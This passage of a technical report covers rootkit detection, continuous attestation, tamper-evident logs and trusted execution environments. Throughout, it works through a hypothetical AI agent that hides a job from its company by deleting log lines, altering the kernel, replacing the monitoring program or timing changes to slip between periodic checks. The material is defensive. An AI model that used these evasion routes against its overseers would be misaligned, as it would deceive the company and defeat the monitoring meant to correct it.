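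Copilot hashed the kernel's code, the code of loaded modules and the system call table, and compared each hash with one it had taken earlier, when the researchers believed the kernel was clean. Hashing existing code doesn't reveal new code that a rootkit adds in an unused part of memory. The PC processors of the time didn't mark which memory held code, so Copilot couldn't distinguish added code from ordinary data. Petroni and colleagues reasoned that added code is harmless if nothing runs it, so they checked the places that could direct the kernel to it. The kernel has many tables that could do this, however, and Copilot checked only the system call table, which rootkits altered most often.

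In tests, Copilot detected 12 public rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation. Nearly all of them altered the system call table, so the result is weak evidence of how well Copilot detects rootkits that use other methods. On x86-64 machines, Linux 6.9 and later no longer use the table to direct system calls, so checking it there would reveal much less.

Frequent checks slowed the machine, probably because the card and the processor competed for access to memory. A web server handled 13.5% less traffic when Copilot ran continuously, 3.8% less when it ran every five seconds and 0.8% less when it ran every 30 seconds.

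The owner has to trust the card, its connection to memory and the original hashes. If a rootkit was already in the kernel when Copilot took those hashes, every later check would match. Petroni and colleagues considered computing the hashes from the installation disc instead, but the kernel changes parts of itself as it starts, so the copy in memory may not match the one on the disc. As with Tripwire, someone also has to decide whether each reported change is legitimate.

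Copilot also couldn't pause the processor or read its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is using. Some registers contain the addresses of important tables, so a rootkit might make the processor use an altered table elsewhere and leave the original for Copilot to inspect. Because the kernel kept running during a check, Copilot could read a list halfway through an update. It could reread the list of modules, which rarely changes, but the process list changes too often for that to work reliably.

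Later designs can do without the extra card. In *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use a second processor that Intel already builds into its machines. The owner then has to trust that processor and its firmware.

### Looking in from the hypervisor

A hypervisor can also read a virtual machine's memory from outside, without extra hardware. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) named this approach virtual machine introspection and presented a prototype called Livewire. Unlike Copilot's card, the hypervisor can pause the virtual machine during a check and read its registers.

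One of Livewire's checks, a "lie detector", listed the running processes from outside the virtual machine, then logged in and requested the same list from the machine's ordinary tools. A process that appeared only in the outside list was probably hidden. In Garfinkel and Rosenblum's tests, this check found the rootkits that hid processes, whether they worked in the kernel or outside it. GhostBuster later used the same cross-view method, but its inside scan had to read the lower-level list through the suspect kernel.

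Another Livewire check hashed the code of running programs and compared the results with known good hashes. Unlike IMA, it could reveal a change that an agent made to the company's monitoring program only in memory. An operating system may leave some of a program's code on disk until the program needs it, so Livewire hashed each program in small blocks and checked only the blocks in memory, which can leave part of the program unchecked.

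Livewire could also respond to some changes as they happened. It made the kernel's code and several sensitive tables read-only, and the hypervisor stopped the virtual machine if anything tried to write to them. In tests, this kept three kernel rootkits from installing themselves, and the researchers measured no slowdown when nothing triggered it. The method suits memory that should never change, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that many other sensitive structures have to change and that Livewire didn't protect them.

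The whole approach relies on the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that a hypervisor is easier to secure than an operating system because it does less, and they cite research hypervisors with only about 30,000 lines of code. They still describe a compromised hypervisor as a catastrophic failure. A company that rents its server would therefore have to trust the cloud provider too.

### Turning raw memory into a list of processes

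From outside the operating system, memory is just a long series of numbered bytes. To find the company's monitoring program, a checker needs information about where the kernel keeps its process list, how one entry leads to the next, and which bytes in each entry hold the program's name. The kernel could provide this information, but then the checker would depend on the software it is supposed to check.

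Even finding the right bytes takes some work. The kernel refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations, but Copilot's card could request only physical locations. For most of the kernel, the 32-bit Linux systems that Copilot monitored had a simple rule:

physical address = virtual address − 0xC0000000

For example, kernel data at virtual address 0xC0100000 would be at physical address 0x00100000 (the numbers are hexadecimal). Modules were in a region without such a rule, so Copilot had to look up each 4-kilobyte block of their memory separately in the kernel's page tables, which record each block's physical address. The page tables themselves followed the simple rule, so Copilot could find them first.

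The checker needs a description of the kernel's data structures, which differ between versions. Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted a tool for analysing crashed Linux systems, which gets this description from the kernel's debugging data. The description can become wrong if a rootkit rearranges the structures or makes the kernel use different ones, and the checker will then correctly read data that the kernel no longer uses.

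An attacker can also use data on the suspect machine to attack the checker. For example, if the last entry in a list points back to the first, a checker that doesn't detect the loop could keep reading forever. Badly formed data might also exploit a bug in the checker. Garfinkel and Rosenblum considered the code that interprets memory the most exposed part of their system, so they ran it as a separate process with few privileges.

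### Checking data that should change

A hash works well for checking kernel code, which should stay the same, but not a process list, which may change many times a second. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the NSA developed the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) to check data that changes. *LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2013) describes how it uses a precise model of a program's expected behavior to check whether critical data structures are consistent, without needing a database of known malware. A related patent application by Wilson, Pendergrass and colleagues covers both the code that an operating system runs and the data it uses.

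Suppose a kernel keeps one record of the processes it can run and another of the processes it reports to users. A model could require every process in the first record to appear in the second. Both records could keep changing without breaking this rule, but a rootkit that deleted a process from only the second would break it. The FU rootkit hid processes on Windows in much this way.

The owner has to trust both the model and whatever supplies the memory. A model that leaves out a structure will miss changes to it, and one written for an older kernel may raise false alarms. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise*, runtime checks can show in detail what an intruder changed, but they make attestation reports larger and harder to judge.

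### RealmEye's test on a confidential virtual machine

A hypervisor can't search a virtual machine's memory for rootkits when the processor shields that memory from it. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search the shielded memory in Arm's version of these confidential virtual machines.

Arm's design includes the Realm Management Monitor, a layer of trusted software that runs beneath the virtual machine's kernel and that the hypervisor can't access. RealmEye runs its checks in this layer and puts no code inside the virtual machine. The owner therefore has to trust the processor, the Realm Management Monitor and the firmware beneath it, but not the hypervisor or the virtual machine's kernel. RealmEye scans the virtual machine's memory just before the machine resumes running. Qu and colleagues say this timing keeps the memory from changing during a scan, which Copilot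 couldn't do.

RealmEye also has to find the system call table, because the kernel loads at a different address each time it starts. It reads a register to calculate where the kernel begins, then searches from there for eight consecutive addresses that all point to kernel code. An untrusted hypervisor can't mislead this search by supplying a false map of the kernel, but the method assumes that a rootkit can't falsify the register.

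Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, a public Linux rootkit that runs as a kernel module. They started a process in the virtual machine and used Diamorphine to hide it. The process disappeared from the virtual machine's own tools, but RealmEye still listed its name and number. As a control, they repeated the comparison on a clean kernel, and the two lists matched exactly. This makes it very likely that the rootkit caused the difference, rather than an error in RealmEye's reading of the list.

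In a second test, the researchers examined the two system call table entries that Diamorphine changes. On the clean kernel, both pointed to the kernel's code. With Diamorphine loaded, both pointed to the memory area where modules load, and RealmEye flagged them.

These results show only that the method works against one rootkit, Diamorphine, which leaves the kernel's process list intact and filters what programs see when they ask for it. A rootkit that removed a process's entry from the list, as FU did, could escape RealmEye's first check, and one that intercepted functions without changing the system call table could escape the second. The clean control is also weak evidence of how many false alarms RealmEye would cause on busy servers with different kernels.

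The researchers ran all their tests on a simulator because nobody yet sells hardware with Arm's confidential computing features. The simulator doesn't model the processor's caches, so the results don't show how long a scan would take on a real server. Scanning 50 processes took about 1.2 million simulated processor cycles, while finding and checking the system call table took about 192 million.

Putting RealmEye's checks in the Realm Management Monitor adds code there that has to interpret memory an attacker may control. Garfinkel and Rosenblum isolated their equivalent code for this reason. Qu and colleagues argue that their design adds no new trust assumption, because the owner already has to trust the monitor. But a bug in the added code could endanger that layer, which protects the virtual machine.

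### MITRE's draft for continuous attestation

A check of the kernel's memory becomes part of attestation when another party receives signed evidence of the result. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to repeat this for as long as a protected machine runs. MITRE wrote the draft with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, and released it for public comment in May. Invary has an interest in the subject, and an article for the company, *Runtime Integrity Measurement Overview* (Peck, 2025), promotes kernel integrity measurement as a way to detect even new rootkits.

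The framework divides the evidence into three layers and also includes controls for AI workloads. The runtime layer has separate checks for the kernel and programs.

| Layer | What it should establish | Main evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The machine is genuine and has approved firmware | A report signed by the hardware, with start-up measurements and firmware versions | Pass or fail |
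| Image | The machine loaded the intended software | Hashes and signatures of software packages, and IMA's start-up list | Pass or fail |
| Runtime, kernel | Nobody has altered the kernel since it started | Hashes of the system call table and the interrupt table, the list of loaded modules, and deeper checks of kernel memory | Pass, alert or fail |
| Runtime, programs | Programs are behaving as expected | New IMA entries, the programs that start, network connections and patterns of system calls | Pass, alert or fail |

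The interrupt table lists the kernel code that the processor runs in response to events such as a signal from a device. The deeper checks examine how structures in kernel memory relate to one another, much as LKIM does, and require a specialised service.

If any layer fails, the whole machine fails. The organisation that relies on it should then withdraw its trust, for instance by refusing to release the keys to encrypted data. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it. An alert without a failure notifies the organisation but leaves trust in place, so operators can refine their description of normal behaviour before enforcing it.

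Operators can leave out the runtime layer, or both the runtime and image layers. Omitted layers don't count towards the verdict, so a machine with an altered kernel could pass if its operator checked only the platform and image. The framework requires operators to disclose which layers they use, and the company would need to read that disclosure before relying on a pass.

The framework also doesn't specify how to collect the kernel evidence. A simple version can use eBPF programs, but these run inside the kernel they are checking, and a rootkit may give them false data. A passing result doesn't by itself show that the observer was outside the kernel's control, so operators must also disclose their method and what it can't detect.

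The component that analyzes the evidence runs inside or next to the protected environment and normally sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps private data on the machine and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network every minute. But without the evidence itself, the company can't repeat the analysis on its own verifier, as it could with a TPM quote and an event log.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

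Spina and colleagues recommend a default interval of 60 seconds between runtime checks. If an agent alters the kernel at a random time and leaves the change in place, the next check will start within 60 seconds, and after 30 seconds on average. Running the check and reporting the result take additional time. The check can detect the change only if it covers the part of the kernel that the agent altered.

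Periodic checks are much less reliable at catching temporary changes, because they show the system's state only when they run. If checks run every 60 seconds and the agent restores the kernel after 10 seconds, the chance that a check runs while the change is there is one in six. If the agent does this ten times, at random and independent times, the chance that at least one check catches it is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. But if the agent can predict the checks, it may be able to avoid all of them.

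Petroni and colleagues suggest running checks at random intervals for this reason. Qu and colleagues also worry that a malicious hypervisor could alert a rootkit in the virtual machine before a scan. In RealmEye's periodic mode, the Realm Management Monitor schedules scans without notifying the hypervisor. But each scan takes time, so if scans ran at regular intervals, a hypervisor might be able to detect the delays and predict the next scan.

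The MITRE draft also lets an organisation request an immediate check, for example after a security warning. This shortens the wait but can't recover evidence of something that has already disappeared. Mao and Chang's system repeats its measurements on a timer inside an Arm TEE, but they exclude attacks that exploit the gap between checking software and using it. Livewire's write protection avoids this gap for the memory it covers, because it responds to the attempted change.

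### What the runtime checks can miss

Spina and colleagues warn that the basic kernel checks miss some kinds of interception. Rootkits that intercept functions with Linux's tracing features can change what the kernel does without altering the system call table, the interrupt table or the list of modules. To detect this, a checker has to list the active interceptions and compare them with a list of expected ones. The framework recommends this check for thorough coverage and requires operators who skip it to disclose the gap.

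The checks on programs look for departures from an expected profile of behaviour, and Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the profile won't trigger a violation. If the company's profile allows for maintenance pauses, an agent that pauses monitoring to hide a job will look like it is doing routine maintenance. The checks also don't examine what a program sends over a permitted network connection.

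Some attacks change only data. Spina and colleagues give the example of a value in a program's memory that determines whether a user is an administrator. Changing it can give someone new privileges without changing the program's code, and the framework relies on the application to handle such attacks. Deleting a line from the company's job log doesn't alter the kernel, so even a perfectly timed check of kernel memory would not detect it.

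### A publisher that sends false results

In MITRE's design, a component called the publisher delivers the verdicts to the organisation that relies on them. A compromised publisher might withhold a failure or resend an old pass. To prevent old results from being accepted as new, each message carries a number that must be higher than the last. A restart begins a new session, and the machine has to pass every check again before the organisation trusts it.

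The framework also treats missing evidence as a failure. If the machine stops supplying evidence, the publisher should report a failure after twice the normal interval, which is two minutes by default. If the publisher stops reporting, the organisation should stop trusting the machine after a set time.

Spina and colleagues say that a publisher can't forge evidence, because it forwards material signed with keys that it doesn't hold. But the publisher signs its status messages with its own key. If the company checks only that signature, a compromised publisher could presumably sign a false message saying the system passed, so the company also has to check the original signature on the evidence.

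The verdicts also go into a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If the publisher sends the company a pass when the log shows a failure, that is evidence of a false report. This works only if the correct verdict reaches the log by a route the publisher can't control, and if somebody compares the log entry with the publisher's report. The log also can't correct a verdict that was wrong from the start. If an altered kernel gives the checker false data, the log and the publisher's report can both show a pass.

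## Can records be kept so that later edits show?

A company can keep records so that later edits show, as long as whoever edits them can't also change what the company checks them against. The company might use a copy on another machine, a hash, or a tag made with a secret key that the server has since erased. These methods are most useful for data that is supposed to change, such as the company's job log, where reference values and memory checks are little help.

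### Sending records to another machine

The simplest method is to send each record to a second machine as soon as the server writes it. Nothing an agent later does to the server can change the copy. The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey observe in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted machine makes more elaborate protection unnecessary. They also mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for the same purpose.

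The agent must not be able to reach the second machine. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) objects that sending logs elsewhere may just move the problem to another part of the network. The objection is fair if the same administrator account works on both machines, but weaker if the second machine only accepts new records, because an intruder then has fewer ways in.

The record also has to leave the server before the agent can alter it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that common Linux loggers put events in a queue and save them a little later. An intruder who gains root access in the meantime can change records still in the queue. In the researchers' tests, existing systems also lost between 31% and 98% of records under heavy load, so a missing record isn't proof of tampering.

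Some machines are offline for long periods. Schneier and Kelsey treat this as a trade-off, in which a machine that intruders might take over as often as once a minute should send its records at least that often, while a safer one can wait longer. Until a machine sends its records, it needs another way to protect them.

### Keys that the server erases

One way is to chain the records by hash, much as a TPM does with measurements. But an agent that controls the server can change a record and recompute all the later hashes, so this reveals edits only if somebody keeps the latest hash off the server.

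Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, solve this problem with a key that keeps changing. The server and a trusted machine first share a secret key, A₀. For each record, the server updates the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), which nobody can produce without that key. The server then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key. Their scheme also encrypts the records, but without that part the steps for record j are:

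Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ || recordⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Here Y is the chain's hash, Z is the tag and A is the key. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. An intruder who steals a key can compute later keys but not earlier ones.

Suppose the missing job was record 500, and an agent took control of the server just after record 520. The agent finds only A₅₂₁. If it deletes record 500, the chain no longer matches the tags on records 501 to 520, and the agent can't make new tags for them. But it has the keys for record 521 onwards, so it can write anything in those records. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier records forward integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* adopts the same boundary for agents' audit logs.

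The scheme assumes that the server erases its old keys and that the trusted machine eventually sees the log. Zhao and colleagues want to preserve the records of the attack by which an intruder gains root access, so the server also has to tag those records before the attack succeeds. An agent that has root access from the start doesn't need such an attack, so forward integrity would protect only the records from before the agent arrived.

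Cutting records off the end is harder to detect. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) warns that forward integrity alone doesn't reveal it. In the example, the agent could delete records 500 to 520 and leave a log that is valid up to record 499. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme offers some protection, because the agent can't add a new record 500 without the erased key A₅₀₀ and can't write the special entry that closes a log properly. The trusted machine will therefore find a log that was never closed. However, a server crash may leave the same kind of log, so the trusted machine can't always distinguish a crash from an attack.

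Zhao and colleagues' own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag for all the records and occasionally saves an encrypted copy of it. A single tag would show an auditor that somebody had changed the log, but not where. An earlier system that stored a tag for every record was more precise, but took 5% more storage and 40% more running time. It also stored the tags unencrypted, so an intruder could restore an old tag and delete everything after it. Nitro lost almost no records in the tests where other systems lost at least 31%. It runs as an eBPF program, so administrators don't have to rebuild the kernel, but the kernel must be intact until the attack.

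A company with several servers can also have them record one another's latest chain hash, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest. An agent that controls one server then can't rewrite that server's older records without contradicting the logs on the others.

### Merkle trees

Verifying that a single record is in a hash chain takes a lot of computation. If the log has one million records, the billing program would have to follow the chain from a particular job's record to the latest hash, which takes about 500,000 steps on average.

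A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The server hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For a log of four records, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the calculation is:

root = H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the server supplies just two hashes, h₄ and H(h₁ || h₂). The billing program computes h₃ from record 3, joins it to h₄ and hashes the pair. It then joins H(h₁ || h₂) to the result and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, the record is in the log. To fake a proof for a record that isn't there, the server would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

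Every time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. Four records need two hashes, eight need three, and about a million (2²⁰) need 20, which take up only 640 bytes with SHA-256. But the billing program must already have the correct root, because an agent that can substitute a different root can also supply a proof that matches it.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, while the same proof with a hash chain might take 800 megabytes. The paper also showed how to prove that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

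The company's second machine could use this by saving the root every night. If Tuesday's root covers the missing job and an agent deletes the line on Wednesday, the server won't be able to prove that Wednesday's log extends Tuesday's. If the agent deletes the line before the server sends Tuesday's root, the proof will succeed and nobody will notice.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the server is honest until somebody takes it over, whereas Crosby and Wallach don't trust the machine that keeps the log. They rely on auditors to request these proofs, and at least one auditor must be honest. They also trust programs to follow the protocol when submitting a record. Auditors don't have to check every root, but every root must have some chance of being checked. If the server can predict that a root won't be checked, it can safely tamper with the records under it. If auditors check a random tenth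 of the roots, a server that tampers on 50 independent occasions has about a 0.5% chance of escaping every check.

A server could also leave records out of its answer to a search. Crosby and Wallach prevent this by adding labels to the tree. When asked for every record marked "important", the server can then prove that its list is complete. This works only if the program that submits the records labels them correctly.

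### Public logs of certificates and software

A transparency log is a log, usually built on a Merkle tree, that outsiders can read and check. The best-known ones list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says this attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

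When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within a set time. Chrome, Safari and some other browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with such promises, typically from two logs. If a log then leaves the certificate out, the signed promise is evidence against it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) stress in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that logs neither prevent nor detect wrongly issued certificates, so site owners, or monitoring services acting for them, have to check the logs for them.

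Software developers use similar logs. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes one for the Go programming language that stores the hashes of published software modules. An attacker can still publish a malicious version, but can't later hide or delete its entry. Another log, Rekor, records software signatures made through Sigstore. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, somebody who takes over a developer's account can produce valid signatures, so developers need to watch the log for ones they didn't make.

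The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) connects these logs to attestation. A log stops a cloud operator from secretly deploying a malicious version of a program, though it can't guarantee that anyone has inspected the program. This protection presumably works only if customers reject any program whose hash isn't in the log.

### Comparing copies and reading entries

A log's operator could keep two versions and show one to a site's owner and the other to somebody visiting a fake copy of the site. Each version would be internally consistent, so all its proofs would pass. People can detect the deception only by comparing the roots they have received. Laurie and colleagues call such comparisons "gossip" but don't specify how to make them. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that gossip for certificate logs is still neither standardised nor in use, although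 13 organisations monitor the logs. It proposes that monitors share and jointly sign what they see, and its prototype supports 32 monitors, of which up to eight can be dishonest.

Another solution is to use witnesses, independent machines that sign a log's root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If there are 15 witnesses and users require signatures from eight, two conflicting versions would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 such devices, held by custodians around the world, but a single team is behind all of them. Encrypted messengers also use transparency logs to reveal whether someone has substituted a user's key. Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026), in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, note that these services currently rely on a small set of outside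 auditors to compare versions of the log.

Witnesses don't read the entries, so they can't tell whether a certificate or program is legitimate. If nobody else reads them either, an illegitimate one can go unnoticed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. All 12 were in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't discover them until September 2025. Its monitoring service, which alerts customers to such certificates, missed them because it didn't handle certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many certificates to review by hand and hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own names.

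Outsiders found the certificates, and Cloudflare misjudged the first two reports it received. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that use this service don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these certificates out. Although the logs worked correctly, 18 months passed before anyone alerted Cloudflare, whose address was on the certificates.

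### False and missing records

All these methods protect a record only after the server has committed it by sending it away, tagging it or including it in a root that somebody else holds. If an altered monitoring program writes that a two-hour job took two seconds, the log will preserve the false entry.

Missing records are easier to notice if the log has a predictable pattern. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) defines a standard for signing and numbering log messages, so a receiver that gets messages 499 and 501 can detect that 500 is missing. A program can also write an entry every minute even when nothing has happened, which makes a longer gap suspicious. Neither technique helps with an event that the program never recorded, because the next event gets the next number.

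The line for Tuesday night's job could be missing for several reasons, and a tamper-evident log would reveal only some of them.

| What the agent did | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Deleted the line after the server had committed it | A failed check or a missing number |
| Replaced the monitoring program with one that skips the job | An unbroken log without the job |
| Altered the kernel to hide the job from the monitoring program | An unbroken log without the job |
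| Used its permission to pause monitoring | A silence, if the program normally writes an entry every minute, but not whether the pause was legitimate |

To find a job that never reached the log, the company needs a second record of it from a source the agent doesn't control. For example, the service that runs the agent's model might have recorded the command, or a network device might have logged a connection the job made. A job that ran all night might also show up on the electricity meter as power that no line in the log accounts for, but one that took two seconds almost certainly wouldn't.

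## Do trusted execution environments change the answer?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes tampering harder if the monitoring program is inside it and the agent is outside. If the agent has root access inside the TEE, the hardware's basic attestation report stays valid whatever the agent changes, and the TEE makes it harder for anyone outside to look for those changes.

Forough and colleagues treat TEEs mainly as a defence against the infrastructure's operator and the host's operating system and hypervisor. The company instead suspects its own agent, which could be running inside or outside the TEE.

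### How a confidential virtual machine works

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect only selected parts of a program, while a confidential virtual machine protects a whole operating system and the programs on it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Arm's is part of a design called CCA. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain AMD's version in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP* and say the others differ from it mostly in names and firmware details.

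AMD's server chips include a small security processor, separate from the main processor, that creates an encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. The memory controller uses this key to encrypt the virtual machine's private memory. The hypervisor never receives the key, so it can't read that memory.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from swapping two encrypted blocks of memory or putting back an old copy of one. The main processor therefore keeps a table of each block's owner and checks it when software or a device accesses memory. If the hypervisor swaps a block, the virtual machine gets an error.

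The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can stop it at any time. It also controls the disk and the network connection, so the virtual machine has to encrypt sensitive data before sending it to either.

### What the launch measurement covers

Before the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes its initial memory block by block. It combines each hash with the previous result, much as a TPM extends a PCR:

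new digest = H(old digest || hash of the block || its address, type and permissions)

The final digest, called the launch measurement, typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, a small set of files the kernel needs to start, and the processor's initial state, according to Asad and colleagues. It doesn't cover anything that loads later, such as programs on a disk or code from the internet. The company's monitoring program would normally be on the disk, so the launch measurement would leave it out.

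Once the virtual machine is running, it can request an attestation report. The report contains the launch measurement, the versions of the security processor's firmware, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, which can include a verifier's nonce. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fuses into each chip.

Asad and colleagues write that attestation of the initial state "says nothing about runtime state". Suppose an agent gains root access inside the virtual machine after launch and replaces the monitoring program. The agent could then request a report itself, using the verifier's new nonce. The signature would be genuine, and the launch measurement would match its reference value because the virtual machine started with approved software.

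The owner also has to compute the reference value, which is the expected measurement, in advance, so building the software twice must produce exactly the same bytes. A timestamp inside one program is enough to change the measurement. This approach suits a fixed system better than one that keeps installing software, and Singh (2026), in *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs*, asks whether it can work for the second kind at all.

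### Adding a virtual TPM

A TPM could record what loads after launch, but it needs a safe place to run. If it runs on the host, the customer has to trust the cloud provider. If it is an ordinary program inside the virtual machine, an agent with root access there can take its keys.

SEV-SNP offers a way around this by dividing a virtual machine into four privilege levels. Software at the highest level can block even the virtual machine's kernel from accessing its memory. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) puts a virtual TPM at this level. The kernel can send it measurements and request quotes, but can't read its signing keys.

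The virtual TPM creates new keys each time the virtual machine starts, then requests a hardware attestation report that includes a hash of its public endorsement key. The verifier checks that the launch measurement in the report includes the approved virtual TPM, that the request came from the highest privilege level, and that the hash matches the key. From then on, Keylime can check the boot log and IMA's list much as it would on a physical server. In the earlier example, IMA could record the replaced monitoring program, and the agent couldn't remove that measurement from the virtual TPM.

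An agent with root access might instead start a fake virtual TPM and send the verifier's requests to it. But the fake couldn't sign with the original's attestation key. If the agent requested a new hardware report to authenticate the fake's keys, the report would show the wrong privilege level.

The new keys should also make a restart noticeable, because the old attestation key stops working. The design is fast, too. The physical TPM that Narayanan and colleagues tested took about a quarter of a second to produce a quote, roughly 25,000 times as long as the virtual one.

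None of this fixes IMA's gaps, including its dependence on an intact kernel. Narayanan and colleagues also exclude attacks that exploit memory errors in running programs, changes made to a file between measurement and use, and code added through eBPF.

### Inside or outside

Suppose the agent has root access on the host, and the company moves its monitoring program into a confidential virtual machine on the same server. If the hardware works as intended, the agent can no longer read the program's memory, change its code or steal the keys that protect its log. The agent could still stop the virtual machine, but that would leave a gap in the log if the program normally writes an entry every minute.

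If a program in a TEE gets its list of jobs from the host's kernel, an agent that has altered that kernel can leave a job out. The TEE is more useful for work that doesn't depend on accurate information from the host, such as storing log entries that have already arrived or checking evidence from other machines.

Now suppose the agent has root access inside the confidential virtual machine. The barrier doesn't protect a monitoring program at the same privilege level from the agent, because both are inside it. The barrier also blocks checks from the hypervisor, like Livewire's, so the company would need something like RealmEye to check from outside whether the kernel has been altered.

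SEV-SNP's privilege levels offer another option. Asad and colleagues mention running a security monitor at the highest level as one use for them. The virtual machine's kernel could not access such a monitor, but the monitor could read the kernel's memory. Like Copilot and Livewire, it would have the problem of interpreting raw memory. Many virtual machines, however, use a simpler arrangement in which the ordinary operating system runs at the highest level, so an agent that controls the kernel controls everything inside the virtual machine.

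The model behind the agent may be in a TEE as well. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 can extend the protected area into the GPU's memory. The GPU supplies its own attestation evidence, which a verifier can check along with the CPU's. This evidence could show a customer that a model is running on genuine hardware in protected mode, but not what the agent's commands did on the company's server, which may be in another building. In the single-agent arrangement that Forough and colleagues outline, external tools and storage are outside the protected area or only partly covered by it.

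### Attacks that need physical access

Every guarantee so far assumes that the hardware works as intended. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device inserted between a server's memory and its motherboard.

WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap exposed the keys that sign Intel's attestation evidence, and Battering RAM exposed secrets from protected memory. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 servers. According to SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security*, it could extract keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, and an attacker could also use stolen attestation keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the equipment for WireTap or TEE.fail costs about $1,000 and that the forged evidence passes Intel's standard verification.

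Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. A fix would probably require new chips anyway, because *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory. However, in December 2025 AMD released firmware against a different physical attack, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model.

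A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. It makes a protected virtual machine keep using old data as if it were current. DDRop affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and on TDX it can also forge attestation reports (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, the attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to the machine to insert a device that costs less than $200 to build.

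Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat such hardware is supposed to protect against. Some users have expected such protection. Narayanan and colleagues assumed an attacker with physical access in 2023, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a firm's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The chip makers' narrower promise is a problem for cloud customers because, as Asad and colleagues point out, the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. A customer who distrusts the company as hypervisor operator must still trust it with physical access to the hardware.

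### Attacks through the host's software

Other recent attacks on SEV-SNP need no physical access, but they all start from control of the host. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) extracted the secret that first-generation SEV-SNP chips use to derive their signing keys. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory and forged its attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) later did the same through a related weakness. The table gives AMD's replies to five of these attacks.

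| Attack | Control needed | What it undermined | AMD's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious microcode (2025) | Administrator rights on the host | Secrecy and integrity of the virtual machine | A fix, which customers can confirm in the attestation report, according to AMD |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Privileged control of the host | Integrity: an attacker could run code inside the virtual machine | A microcode patch, according to CISPA, the German research centre that found the flaw |
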